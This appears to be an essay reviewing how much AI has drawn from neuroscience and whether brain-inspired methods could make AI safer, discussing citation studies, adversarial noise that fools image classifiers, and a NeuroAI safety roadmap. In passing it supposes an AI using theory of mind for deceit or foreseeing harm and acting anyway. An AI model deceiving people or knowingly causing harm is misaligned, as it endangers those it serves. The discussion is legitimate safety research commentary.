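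*Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists* (Kording, October 2026) argues that a recent analysis of the philosophy of NeuroAI gets things backwards. In philosophy, quietists decline to take sides on deep questions whose answers wouldn't change anything they do. Engineers can often take the same attitude. Someone who wants a faster attention layer needn't decide whether it "really" does what the brain does, as long as a matched control shows that it helps. They do need an answer if they are deciding whether to pay for more neuroscience in the hope of better AI.

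### What AI has taken from neuroscience

Citations offer one measure of how much AI owes to neuroscience. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, reports an analysis of citations between the fields. The connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. Duarte concludes that the machinery and operating principles behind AI's recent achievements owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience.

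Citations can overstate or understate how much a method owes to neuroscience. An engineer may cite the visual cortex as decoration for a method found by trial and error. Another may use convolution without citing Hubel and Wiesel because it has become common knowledge. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of an early computer is an extreme case of overstatement. According to The Transmitter, its only citation was to McCulloch and Pitts's paper on neurons, and von Neumann spent a whole chapter on whether the machine was sufficiently brain-like. Judged by citations alone, the machine would seem to have come entirely from neuroscience, yet computers soon developed in ways that had little to do with brains.

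The Transmitter published two commentaries on Duarte's analysis. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate the influence of neuroscience, and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, though it admits this is less quantitative. That's a fair point, but tracing people can also mislead, because a neuroscientist who joins an AI company may succeed there through mathematics unrelated to neurons.

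The other commentary says that the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is a substantial footprint, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. But in a fast-growing field, the number of such papers can rise while their share falls. If neuro-inspired papers rose from 100 to 200 a year while all AI papers rose from 1,000 to 10,000, their share would fall from 10% to 2%. A parallel also isn't evidence of borrowing from the brain, as the learned constant in OpenAI's attention layers shows.

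The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, who has spent almost two decades in neuroscience and at Google Brain and Meta. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. This fits Duarte's finding about tools, but the long-term claim is hard to test because any lack of results can be explained by saying that more time is needed.

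### Whether brains are a good model for safe AI

Some advocates care more about making AI safe than about making it more capable. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they usually handle new situations, explore without disaster, understand what others mean and cooperate. Mineault and colleagues assess eight proposals, from simulating brains cell by cell to working out which "loss functions" the brain minimises. They consider how each could help with robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people mean) or assurance (checking that it works as intended), and favour those that would improve safety without greatly increasing capability.

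Robustness has the clearest motivation. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter by a co-author of the roadmap, describes a network that correctly classified a photograph of a chihuahua. With added noise too faint for a person to notice, the network classified the dog as a microwave with high confidence, while people still see a dog in the altered picture. More data and computation have not solved this problem.

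The comparison isn't quite fair, because an attacker can design the noise for an artificial network but not for a particular person's brain. Still, the brain does resist noise designed for artificial networks, and that resistance would be useful in a self-driving car. According to the essay, researchers don't know where it comes from.

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that copying a whole human brain would also copy its faults, such as the tendency to lie, fight wars and treat outsiders badly. They propose copying only the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation.

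This reply works best for perception, since recognising a dog in a noisy picture doesn't require human motives. It works less well for theory of mind, which the roadmap also recommends, because kindness and deceit may depend on much the same ability. A nurse uses theory of mind to notice that a patient is frightened, and a swindler uses it to judge which lies a victim will believe. Copying the ability therefore doesn't ensure that it will be used well.

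Copying only the kindness therefore requires knowing what makes people use the ability well, and neuroscientists don't yet have a good account of that. The essay in The Transmitter lists how people balance competing rewards, and how they simulate other minds to cooperate, among the poorly understood aspects of cognition. Mineault and colleagues think selective copying is easiest for the brain's goals and algorithms, and more speculative for a detailed simulation. A detailed simulation would reproduce any trait its makers don't know how to remove.

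The paper from the 2025 US National Science Foundation workshop supports a different part of the safety case. A system that predicts the results of its own actions, as Zador and colleagues recommend, could stop before knocking someone over. But it could also, in Zador's terms, know without caring, and go ahead even though it foresaw the fall.

The roadmap's proposal to use neuroscience methods for interpretability has an advantage over its other proposals because it doesn't require AI to resemble a brain. Ablation, for example, works on a network whether or not its parts correspond to anything biological. Progress may still be slow. As The Transmitter's essay on the brain's "exclusive rights" notes, ChatGPT's developers know all its connections and weights, but this has not given anyone an immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

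Fine-tuning AI on recordings of brain activity would test the value of resemblance more directly. Mineault and colleagues hope it could help models learn from a few examples and handle unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could train one model on recordings paired with the pictures people were looking at, and another on the same recordings paired with the wrong pictures. If both became equally hard to fool, the extra training would explain the gain. If only the correctly paired recordings helped, the model would have learned something from the brain data that it had not learned in its earlier training.
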